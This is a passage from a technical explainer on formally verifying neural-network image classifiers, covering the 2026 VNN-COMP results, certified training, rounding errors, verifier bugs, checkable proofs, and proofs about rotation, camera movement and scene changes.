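A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of clauses, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ is 1 if the clause is broken, which happens only when $a$ and $c$ are 0 and $b$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The network adds up one such unit per clause to count the broken clauses. To reject inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, it can compute a second total by adding up $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1)$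 for each variable $t$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If the specification forbids both totals from being zero at once, a counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. A fast verifier that always gave the right answer would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a traffic-sign classifier may be easier to verify than a network built to encode a difficult puzzle. Even some of those puzzle networks are not hard in practice. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools got all of them right. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out fast methods that sometimes return no answer, such as CROWN without splitting.

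The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of weights than on how many hidden units could have either sign within the ball. That count depends on the size of the ball and on how engineers trained the network. In the worst case, each additional uncertain unit doubles the number of cases, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more unit in the same time.

### The 2026 competition

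The yearly competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Whoever proposed a set chose its time limits, generally totalling no more than six hours. Every team used rented computers of equal cost, and most chose one whose graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for an undecided problem. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each set got 100.

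Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, PyRAT third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list alpha-beta-CROWN as the winner every year from 2021 to 2024, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report another win in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

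The winner settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This share is a poor measure of performance on image classifiers, because almost a third of the problems concerned networks that classify sentences and have about 4,000 parameters. The next table gives Ladner and colleagues' figures for alpha-beta-CROWN on five sets of problems about changes to an image's pixels.

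| Network | Adjustable numbers | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, 10 classes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

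VGG16 is by far the largest of these networks, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, 15 of them in under 30 seconds each and the other three in 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values in the picture. The published results identify the properties only by number, so they don't show which proofs covered a few pixels and which covered the whole picture. At least one proof covered the whole picture, but the competition report doesn't give the cap on the change. The results show that a verifier can run on a network of this size, but not that the network withstands noticeable changes.

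Vision transformers are a newer type of classifier that compares different patches of a picture with each other. These comparisons involve multiplying computed values, and the products are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. The proposers therefore made the two networks shallow and narrow, and the networks classified only 59.78% and 62.21% of test pictures correctly. Even with a cap of 1/255, the winner failed to settle 77 of the 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The proposers had already removed the problems that a simple use of CROWN could prove, so the share of problems proved understates what verifiers can do on these networks. The same is true of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets.

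The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1 to save memory and power. A tiny change in a pixel can flip such a value, which probably makes useful bounds hard to calculate. The caps were also large, up to 15 steps of brightness, and the winner found most of the counterexamples within five seconds. The lack of proofs is therefore largely due to the networks, since no verifier can prove a false property. Another set, MetaRoom, covers tiny camera movements, and others attach an image generator to the network.

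### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used it to build the verifier in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. The same group entered nnenum, an older tool that won the first competition in 2020. It came eleventh with 489 points, but it ran without a graphics processor and attempted only about half of the sets.

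Wehbe and Bak are specialists, so their result doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. Most of the methods in Vibecheck were also already known, though its developers describe its graphics-processor solver as "maybe new". Vibecheck is still good evidence that two experts can now catch up with years of other people's programming in a couple of months. Verifiers will probably improve faster now that researchers can test new ideas with much less work. It is harder to predict how much larger the networks can get. Vibecheck settled 33 of 60 especially difficult robustness problems and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38, so neither has overcome the rapid growth in the number of cases.

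### Training a network for verification

Those 60 problems come from networks that researchers trained to make proofs possible. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights so that it gives the right answer on each training picture. *Certified training* also calculates bounds over a ball around each picture and adjusts the weights to raise the lowest margin the bounds allow. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes and its bounds tighter, so a verifier has less splitting to do.

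Certified training lowers accuracy. Ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network from the first section, which came from certified training on the same collection, had 83.54% accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at a cap of 2/255. Ladner and colleagues describe such results as state of the art. With a cap of 8/255, a network of the same design had only 57.19% accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. Engineers who want proofs at that cap would therefore have to accept a classifier that gets more than two in five unchanged photographs wrong.

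Widening the network doesn't necessarily raise its certified accuracy. At 2/255, a wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the photographs, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. The wider network may be more robust, since the property could hold for some of the undecided photographs, but nobody has proved it. At 8/255, timeouts were below 1.5% for both widths, so most of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy is due to real counterexamples.

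The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit in 2,994 of 60,000 attempts across six networks. These timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing time. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger pictures, certified accuracy was about 28% even with a cap of 1/255.

### From test images to new images

A certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 photographs rests on 6,604 separate proofs. Each proof covers only the images that differ from one of those photographs by at most two steps of brightness in each of 3,072 values. A new photograph will almost certainly differ by more than that from all of them, so none of the proofs will cover it.

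The proofs also don't constrain what the network does outside the balls. The test photographs all come from the same collection and show the same ten kinds of object. The network has proofs for 66% of them, yet it misclassifies over 16% even when they are unaltered. A proof about one photograph of a lorry didn't prevent a mistake on another. Ten times as many proofs wouldn't change this, because nobody could show that the balls cover every picture of a lorry.

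The proofs support an estimate of about 66%, give or take a percentage point, for new photographs from the same source, but this extrapolation relies on ordinary statistics.

The engineers could instead run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives. On the TinyImageNet network, alpha-beta-CROWN often needed 20 to 40 seconds for a proof. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second takes at least 600 more pictures. Simple bounds are faster to compute but prove less.

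### Rounding errors

The calculations so far have treated numbers as exact, but computers round after every step, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can give different results. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* with the function $x/(|x|+1)$, which some networks use instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as $x$ rises. In the usual 32-bit format, it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$.

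Rounding errors can build up over many layers, and Manino and colleagues write that they are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. Part of the problem is that the verifier may round a slightly negative bound up to a positive one. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the car's computer also rounds, perhaps in a different order, so a correct proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program in the car.

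One approach is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 adjustable numbers. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11%, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. Supplying code for the mathematical functions that the networks use barely helped. The verifiers have improved since researchers began publishing test problems of this kind, but they are still far from handling a realistic image classifier.

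Rounding also makes it harder to judge a competition. Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Now the input must meet the limits exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

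### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier that uses a sound method can still give wrong answers, because its code can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and alpha-beta-CROWN one. The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. Such errors are easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output.

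A false proof is much harder to detect, since the tool usually returns only a verdict. The organisers can catch it if another tool finds a counterexample or if they already know the right answer. They included the puzzle networks for this reason, along with a set in which the proposers hid counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only wrong answer was in that set. It settled 59 of the 60 problems correctly but scored lower than Vibecheck, which settled 53 and got none wrong.

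Without such checks, a tool called ACT got credit for proving all 200 vision transformer properties in about a second each, while the overall winner proved 123. The proposers had removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples, so a program that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. A bug in ACT seems at least as likely as a much better method, because ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, compared with the winner's 127, and gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

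One entrant, SobolBox, deliberately bases its "proved" verdicts on testing. It runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for extreme outputs and declares the property proved if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave only two wrong answers in the main track.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier's result can be easier to trust if it comes with a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the proof can be a list of cases, each with a reason why it contains no counterexample. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and then checks each reason.

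In the tiny network from the start of this section, a counterexample would be an $x$ for which $1.5 - h_1 - h_2$ is zero or less. If $x$ is at least zero, this condition becomes $1.5 - x \le 0$. The specification also requires $x \le 1$. Adding the two inequalities cancels $x$ and leaves $1.5 \le 1$, which is impossible. The case of negative $x$ works the same way. Farkas's lemma guarantees that for any set of linear inequalities with no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives such a contradiction. Finding the numbers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions.

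Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used this lemma in an independent checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou. Their work gives stronger assurance that Marabou's proofs are correct. They hope it will make network verifiers easier to use in proof assistants, which are programs for writing proofs that a computer checks.

Large networks still need a specialised verifier to do the search, because doing everything inside a proof assistant, though more thorough, is impractical (Daggitt, 2026). Even writing down a network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers, which counts as small, may crash the proof assistant.

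A checker of this kind guards against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. It can't detect that the car's computer rounds differently, or that the specification leaves out the views the car will encounter. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. In 2026, a tool could still earn its points for proving a property by reporting only the verdict.

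## Proofs about rotation and camera movement

The bound calculations in the last section started from a ball, in which each pixel value can change independently. When a camera turns, nearly every pixel value changes, but all the changes depend on one number, the angle. Researchers therefore look for *pixel bounds*, a lower and an upper limit on each pixel's value that hold for every picture the turn can produce. A verifier can start from these bounds instead of a ball and carry them through the network as before.

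The simplest case is a picture that rotates about its own centre, as when a sign hangs crooked or the camera tilts sideways.

### From an angle to a pixel value

To rotate a picture by an angle $\theta$, a program goes through the pixels of the new picture and works out which point of the old picture each one shows. If the centre is at $(x_c, y_c)$, the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ shows the point

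$$u_0 = x_c + (u - x_c)\cos\theta - (v - y_c)\sin\theta, \qquad v_0 = y_c + (u - x_c)\sin\theta + (v - y_c)\cos\theta$$

Going the other way, from old pixels to new ones, would leave some new pixels without a value.

When an image is rotated by 5 degrees, a pixel 20 columns to the right of the centre gets its value from a point in the original image that is 19.92 columns to the right of the centre and 1.74 rows below it. This point lies between four pixels. *Bilinear interpolation* averages the four and gives the nearer ones more weight. The upper two pixels count for 26% and the lower two for 74%, so if the upper two are white (1) and the lower two are black (0), the new pixel gets the value 0.26.

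As the angle grows from 0 to 5 degrees, the source point moves along an arc, and the pixel's value changes with the part of the picture the point passes over. A plot of the value against the angle is a curve with a kink wherever the source point passes from one group of four pixels to the next. Together, the curves for all the pixels describe the rotated pictures exactly. But their formulas contain sines, cosines and products, while the verifiers in the last section work with straight-line limits.

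### Listing every distinct picture

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presented VeriVis, an early tool that avoids the curves by rounding each source point to the nearest pixel instead of interpolating. A pixel then keeps its value until its source point crosses the midline between two pixels in the original picture, so a continuous range of angles produces only a finite number of different pictures. VeriVis calculates the angles at which the picture changes and runs the network once for each resulting picture. If the network gives an allowed answer every time, the property is proved. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, there are at most 95,496 angles to try.

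This proof doesn't require knowing the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could apply VeriVis to commercial services from Google, Microsoft and others, as well as to large classifiers and steering networks that the verifiers of 2017 could not handle. They checked 12 kinds of change on 15 systems and proved the property for about 31.7% of the test images on average. They also found thousands of counterexamples, each a real failure because the system gave the wrong answer on an actual picture.

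The number of pictures depends on the kind of change. A uniform change of brightness has only 511 possible values, from −255 to 255, whatever the size of the picture. For a rotation, the count can grow with the square of the number of pixels, and for a shear in two directions, with the cube. Combining changes multiplies their counts. If the engineers also allow shifts of up to 10 whole pixels in each direction, there are 441 shifts for every angle and about 42 million pictures in all. A computer that classifies 1,000 pictures a second would need almost 12 hours to check one photograph.

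Rounding also makes the pictures less realistic, because it leaves jagged edges where a camera would record shades of grey. With interpolation, almost any change in the angle alters some pixel slightly, so the list of possible pictures becomes far too long. Later methods therefore use bounds that contain all the pictures instead of listing them.

### Why separate ranges are too loose

The simplest pixel bounds give each pixel one range for all angles. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a black picture with 28 rows contains a white vertical line one pixel wide, which a network should read as the digit 1. The line can shift right by any amount from 0 to 4 pixels, so it can reach five columns. Each of the 140 pixels in those columns is white for some shifts and black for others, so each gets the range from 0 to 1.

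Those ranges include every shifted line, but they also include a solid white block, random speckles and a black picture. To prove the property from these ranges, a verifier would have to show that the network classifies even the black picture as a 1. No shift can make the line vanish, but each pixel has its own range, so the ranges don't capture the fact that a pixel only turns black because its neighbour turns white.

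Letting the bounds depend on the shift solves this problem. For a shift $s$ between 0 and 1, the first column has the value $1 - s$ and the second $s$. Both are straight lines in $s$, so the verifier can use them as they are. The two values always add up to 1, which rules out the blank picture. The sloping limits in the last section helped for the same reason.

Over a longer range, one line is no longer enough. If $s$ goes from 0 to 2, the middle column brightens from 0 to 1 and then darkens again. A straight line that stays above this curve must be at least 1 at $s = 1$, and the best such lines leave a lot of empty space near the ends. *Piecewise-linear* bounds use several lines at once. Here the upper limit can be whichever is lower of $s$ and $2 - s$, which follows the curve exactly and halves the area between the limits:

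$$0 \;\le\; \text{middle column} \;\le\; \min(s,\; 2 - s)$$

The lower limit is still zero because the region between the limits can't have dents, which would force the verifier to treat parts of the region as separate cases. So at $s = 1$ the bounds still allow all three columns to be black. The engineers can exclude this blank picture by splitting the range at $s = 1$ and running the verifier twice, since the lines are exact on each half.

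### DeepG and the step that makes the bounds sound

For a rotated photograph, nobody can read off the right lines by eye. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues published a method called DeepG that finds them automatically. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe three steps for the lower limit of each pixel:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a number of sample angles, and find the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
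2. Calculate a number $L$, called a *Lipschitz constant*, that limits how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change as the angle changes.
3. Use $L$ to work out how far the curve could dip below the line between the samples, and lower the line by that amount.

The first step alone would only be a test, because the curve may dip at an angle that nobody sampled. The other two steps turn it into a proof. If the gap in the middle of an interval of width $w$ is $r$, it can't be smaller than $r - Lw/2$ anywhere in that interval. For example, if $L$ is 0.9 per degree, the interval is 0.1 degrees wide and the gap in the middle is 0.02, the gap could fall to 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025, so lowering the line by 0.025 is enough. The program can halve the interval and check the middle of each half, which often shows that a smaller correction is enough. DeepG keeps halving the worst interval until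 little uncertainty is left. The upper limit works the same way.

Proving that a network will still classify a picture correctly when it is rotated takes a lot of computation. When Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on small photographs from CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, it needed about 2,390 seconds per picture. Their own method, Super-DeepG, took 1.9 seconds with its fastest settings. It replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Of 100 pictures, the network classified only 74 correctly before rotation, and both methods proved the property for 65.

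Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, extended DeepG to piecewise-linear bounds, usually with two lines above and two below. They compared these with single lines on 50 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST. For one network and rotations of 10 degrees, the piecewise bounds raised the share of pictures with a proof from 20% to 48%. The other 52% remained undecided after 30 minutes each, with no counterexamples found. For a different network and rotations of 15 degrees, the verifier found proofs for 2% of the pictures, counterexamples for 32% and neither for 66%.

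### Better bounds or smaller pieces

Batten and colleagues tried to avoid splitting the range of angles, because each piece needs its own run of the verifier, but Cohen and colleagues split it into smaller pieces. For digits that rotate by up to 30 degrees either way, Batten and colleagues' piecewise-linear method proved 91% robust with pieces of 6 degrees, and Cohen and colleagues' method, Super-DeepG, proved 86% with pieces of the same size. With pieces of 1 degree, Super-DeepG proved 98% robust, which was every digit the network had classified correctly. It took 0.40 seconds per picture, compared with 28.3 seconds for the piecewise-linear method on different hardware.

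For a single angle, smaller pieces seem better, provided the bounds still depend on the angle. FGV, a very fast tool that uses a separate range for each pixel, proved only 23% of the CIFAR-10 pictures even when it cut the 20-degree range into ten million pieces. Super-DeepG proved 65% with 20 pieces. FGV does much better on networks trained to suit it, and on one of them it proved 63.2% for the same rotations, about as many as Super-DeepG.

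Splitting becomes impractical when several things change at once. The rotation proofs for digits needed 60 pieces of 1 degree each. With 60 pieces for each of the six numbers in a camera pose, one photograph would take $60^6$, or about 47 billion, runs of the verifier. Larger pictures are harder too. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG verified 18 of 100 pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network that had no special training for rotation.

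### A flat object from another viewpoint

Rotating a picture imitates only one kind of camera movement. When a camera photographs a stop sign from an angle, the far edge of the sign looks shorter than the near edge. No combination of rotating, shifting, stretching and shearing a picture produces this effect, because these operations all keep parallel lines parallel.

Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended the method to such views. They rely on a rule from geometry. If an object is flat, two photographs of it from different positions are related by a *homography*, a transformation that a table of nine numbers describes completely:

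$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}$$

$K$ describes the lens, $R$ the camera's turn and $t$ its shift. The surface faces in direction $n$ and is at distance $d$ from the first camera position. To move a point, the program multiplies $(u_0, v_0, 1)$ by $H$ to get three numbers, then divides the first two by the third. This division makes distant parts of the object appear smaller. In the transformations that earlier methods could handle, the third number is always 1.

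The formula cannot represent a van that blocks the view or a piece of wall that comes into sight from behind the sign. It also moves brightness values without changing them, so a patch of glare stays fixed to the paint. On a real sign, the glare would move across the surface as the camera moved.

When the camera only turns to the side, a movement called *yaw*, the source of a pixel is

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u - x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi}, \qquad v_0 = y_c + f\,\frac{v - y_c}{f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi}$$

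Here $\psi$ is the angle and $f$ is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. With an illustrative focal length of 50 pixels and a yaw of 5 degrees, the source of the centre pixel lies 4.4 pixels to the side, because $u - x_c$ is zero and the first formula reduces to $f\tan\psi$. The source moves by 5.0 pixels for a pixel 16 columns to one side of the centre and by 4.7 for a pixel 16 columns to the other. If those pixels are also 16 rows below the centre, their sources move down by about half a pixel on the first side and up by 0.4 on the other. The picture therefore grows on one side and shrinks on the other, as expected in a slanted view.

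The yaw formula doesn't include the distance or direction of the surface. Turning a camera on the spot doesn't reveal anything hidden behind other objects, so the formula holds for a scene of any shape, except at the edge of the picture, where new things come into view. The object has to be flat only when the camera also changes position.

### The Lipschitz step for a homography

To prove anything from these formulas, Durand and colleagues need a limit on how fast each pixel's value can change. The division causes a difficulty, because a source point moves infinitely fast at any angle where the denominator is zero. In their tests this would happen only at turns of 72 to 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they studied. Within such a range, the sideways speed of the source point is

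$$\frac{du_0}{d\psi} = \frac{f\left[f^2 + (u - x_c)^2\right]}{\left[f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi\right]^2}$$

The paper proves that its highest value occurs either at one end of the range or at one other easily calculated angle, so the program only has to check three angles. In the example with a focal length of 50 pixels, the source of the centre pixel moves at most 0.88 pixels per degree, and the source of the pixel 16 columns away moves at most 1.03.

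To calculate the limit $L$, the program multiplies the highest sideways speed by the steepest change in brightness between neighbouring columns, does the same for the rows, and adds both products to the slope of the bounding line. It can then use $L$ to shift the lines outwards, as DeepG does, until they enclose the whole curve, and pass them to a verifier called VENUS.

A mistake in $L$ would make the proof unsound. According to the paper's list of corrections, in April 2026 the team added the missing slope of the bounding line to its code for the piecewise-linear method. Without that term, $L$ can be too small, and the bounds may leave out pictures that the camera could take. Bugs like this are hard to notice because they tend to produce more proofs.

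### What Durand and colleagues could prove

They tested the method on networks from the verification competition, using 100 pictures from each collection and applying one movement at a time. The next table gives the share of pictures for which they proved that a correct answer stays the same over the whole range of the movement.

| Camera movement | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | German traffic signs |
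|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting sideways, 0 to 5 degrees | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Turning up or down, 0 to 5 degrees | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moving forwards, 0 to 1 metre | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Moving sideways, 0 to 1 metre | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Moving vertically, 0 to 1 metre | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The digit and photograph networks did best when the camera tilted or moved sideways. Under the paper's assumptions, these movements rotate or shear the picture without a perspective effect, and engineers often include such pictures in training. The proved share fell quickly as the range of movement grew. For yaw on the digits, it was 76% at 1 degree, 68% at 2, 57% at 3, 41% at 4, 25% at 5 and zero at 10.

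The degrees and metres in these results are hard to relate to a real car. The images of handwritten digits didn't come from a camera of known focal length, so the researchers chose values that gave reasonable-looking changes. For the mechanic's road camera, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the centre of the picture by about 145 pixels. The sign would leave its cut-out patch, and the software would have to find it again before the classifier could process it. The formulas for changes of position also treat the picture as part of the ground, like a road marking. An upright sign facing the camera would slide across the picture rather than shear when the camera moves sideways.

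Another uncertainty is what to show at the edges, because turning the camera brings in pixels from outside the original photograph. Durand and colleagues made these pixels black. When they used a mirror image of the picture instead, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with a proof for a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees rose from 34% to 42%. The change made no difference for the traffic signs.

### Not proved and shown to fail

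The 0% share for the traffic signs doesn't mean that the network misreads every sign when the camera moves, partly because 178 of 600 attempts ran out of time without an answer. Verification took almost an hour and a half on average. Timeouts also occurred on a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network. For a yaw of up to 5 degrees, VENUS proved 6 of 100 cases and ran out of time on 50.

Even when VENUS finishes without a proof, the network may be right about every view. VENUS is complete for the bounds it receives, meaning that if any picture within them gets a different answer, VENUS will find one. But the bounds are wider than the set of views, so no camera position may produce the picture it finds, as with the blank picture in the example of the white line. To show that the network fails, someone has to name an angle, produce the picture for that angle and run the network on it. Durand and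 colleagues describe some of the networks as highly vulnerable to camera movement, which is a stronger claim than their table of proofs can support.

Looser bounds may explain part of the decline at large angles. Durand and colleagues used one set of bounds for the entire range, and they mention splitting the range as the usual remedy. For rotated digits, Cohen and colleagues gained 12 percentage points by cutting each piece into six. But the traffic-sign network classifies only 81.54% of unaltered German test pictures correctly, according to Ladner and colleagues, so it may have misclassified some of the 100 signs before the camera moved. The network also rounds its internal values, which probably makes it hard to verify here, as it did for simple pixel changes.

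Durand and colleagues also tried a more practical case, a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They trained it on pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, including some with random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective, and it was right on 594 of 656 test pictures. They then took a sample of the pictures it classified correctly and tried to prove that small camera movements don't change the answer. They succeeded for 16% of the sample when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres and for 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree.

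The figure for 10 centimetres is surprising, because such a small movement barely changes what an aircraft on approach sees. If the aircraft is 100 metres above the ground, the researchers' formulas move each point in the picture by less than a fiftieth of a pixel, assuming the illustrative focal length of 50. The method may be part of the explanation. In the tests on competition networks, the researchers accepted an error of 0.01 in the search for each correction, and their procedure shifts every bound outwards by at least that much, or about 2.5 steps of brightness on the scale from 0 to 255. If they used the same setting for the runway, a proof would have to cover small independent changes to the brightness of every pixel as well as the movement, and a network without robust training often fails under such changes. The 1% for rotations is probably more informative, since a turn of 1 degree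 would move the picture by almost a whole pixel.

Running the classifier on a few thousand pictures from within each range would be a way to check this with little computation. A single wrong answer would show that the classifier fails somewhere in the range for that picture.

### Smoothing over camera poses

In 2022, Hu and colleagues published a method that gives guarantees about camera movement without any bounds on pixels or hidden units. It replaces the classifier with a program that takes a camera pose, draws many random poses nearby, produces the picture for each, runs the network on every picture and returns the most common answer. Researchers call this *smoothing*.

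A small movement of the camera can't change the result of the vote by much, because most of the poses that were likely before the movement are still likely after it. If the random offsets along one axis follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard formula for smoothing gives a radius within which the answer stays the same:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

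The winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, and no other class gets more than $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. If $\sigma$ is 2 degrees, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the radius is about 2.6 degrees. The formula doesn't depend on the size or design of the network, so smoothing works for classifiers that are much too large for a verifier.

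The guarantee is only probabilistic, however, because the program has to estimate the shares from a sample of poses. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 random poses, the true share is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius in the example is 4.9 degrees. Up to one in a thousand such statements may be wrong. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues don't count smoothing as an alternative to their method. Batten and colleagues also note that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

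The guarantee also applies to the vote, not the network. In the example with a share of 0.9, the network gives a different answer for one nearby pose in ten. Engineers who want to rely on the radius must therefore run the vote in the car, which means running the network perhaps a thousand times for each decision.

Each of those runs needs a picture from a pose that the camera has never taken. Durand and colleagues point out that the methods of Hu and colleagues, including a later one from 2024 that smooths over pixels, require a *point cloud* of the scene, which is a long list of points on its surfaces from which a program can calculate the view from any position. Researchers can prepare one for a room in a laboratory, but a car that reaches an unfamiliar junction has no dense model of everything around the sign, only its own photographs and perhaps some distance measurements.

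### MetaRoom

Hu and colleagues also turned their indoor scenes into MetaRoom, a set of problems for the yearly verification competition. The networks have four or six layers and sort pictures of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. The pictures come from a very dense point cloud, and the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. Solving these problems requires an ordinary proof about the network itself, which smoothing does not provide.

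For each problem, the proposers calculated the lowest and highest value of every pixel over the permitted movement. The verifier receives only these ranges, which don't show that all the pixels depend on the same camera position. Ladner and colleagues give movements of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. With a focal length of 50 pixels, a turn of 0.00025 degrees would shift the picture by about 0.0002 pixels.

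The radii may be so small partly because of how the pictures are made. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point that falls on it, so even a slight movement can bring a different point to the front and change the colour abruptly. The range for that pixel then has to include both colours.

Each of the 93 proofs that one tool found for the 100 MetaRoom properties in 2026 therefore covers very little. A proof with a radius of 0.00025 degrees in both directions covers 0.0005 degrees, so covering a 10-degree turn about one axis would take 20,000 proofs for one view of one room. Covering the half-degree error left by the mechanic who put the camera back out of line would take 1,000. Covering a metre of movement would take 50,000 proofs at the smaller of the two radii above, and covering every combination of that movement with the 10-degree turn would take a billion.

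## Proofs about scene changes using simulated and generated images

A homography describes how the picture of a flat sign changes when the camera moves, but not how the picture of a whole street changes. For that, the engineers need a program that can draw the street from any camera pose. Such a *scene model*, written $g$, turns a list of settings $s$ into an image. The settings might be the distance to the sign in metres, the angle of the camera in degrees and the height of the sun. If $S$ is the range of settings, the specification becomes

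$$\forall s \in S:\quad F(g(s)) = \text{stop sign}$$

Engineers no longer have to define a stop sign in pixels, because the settings record that the program has drawn one. They can write "5 to 50 metres away and up to 30 degrees to the side" as ranges for two numbers. The verifier then treats $g$ and the classifier as a single function with a few inputs. This works only if the verifier can calculate bounds for both.

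### Simulators

In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020) proposed writing specifications with the simulators that carmakers already use to train and test their networks. Their example is pedestrian detection. A simulator has settings for the number and positions of pedestrians, so a specification can require the network to find all of them in every picture the simulator can produce.

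The trial used a short script that places white obstacles, each one pixel in size, on a black picture. The network had to raise an alarm whenever an obstacle lay in the bottom half. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, proved that the network never misses such an obstacle. The proof took 0.04 seconds for pictures of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. Three other solvers failed to finish the 7 by 7 case within an hour. By the paper's count, the script can draw 19,650 different pictures of that size, so a program could have run the network on all of them in a few seconds. A proof is more useful when a setting such as an angle varies continuously, because the possible pictures are then too many to list.

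The specialised verifiers described earlier are much faster than these solvers, but the simulator remains an obstacle. A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings, and someone has to translate its code for shadows, textures and reflections into formulas that a verifier can process. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left that to later work.

### Learned generators

Verifiers can already process neural networks, so researchers can avoid the translation by training a network to generate the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway. The steering network takes a wing camera's picture, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and estimates two numbers instead of choosing a class: how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its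 nose points away from the runway's direction. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

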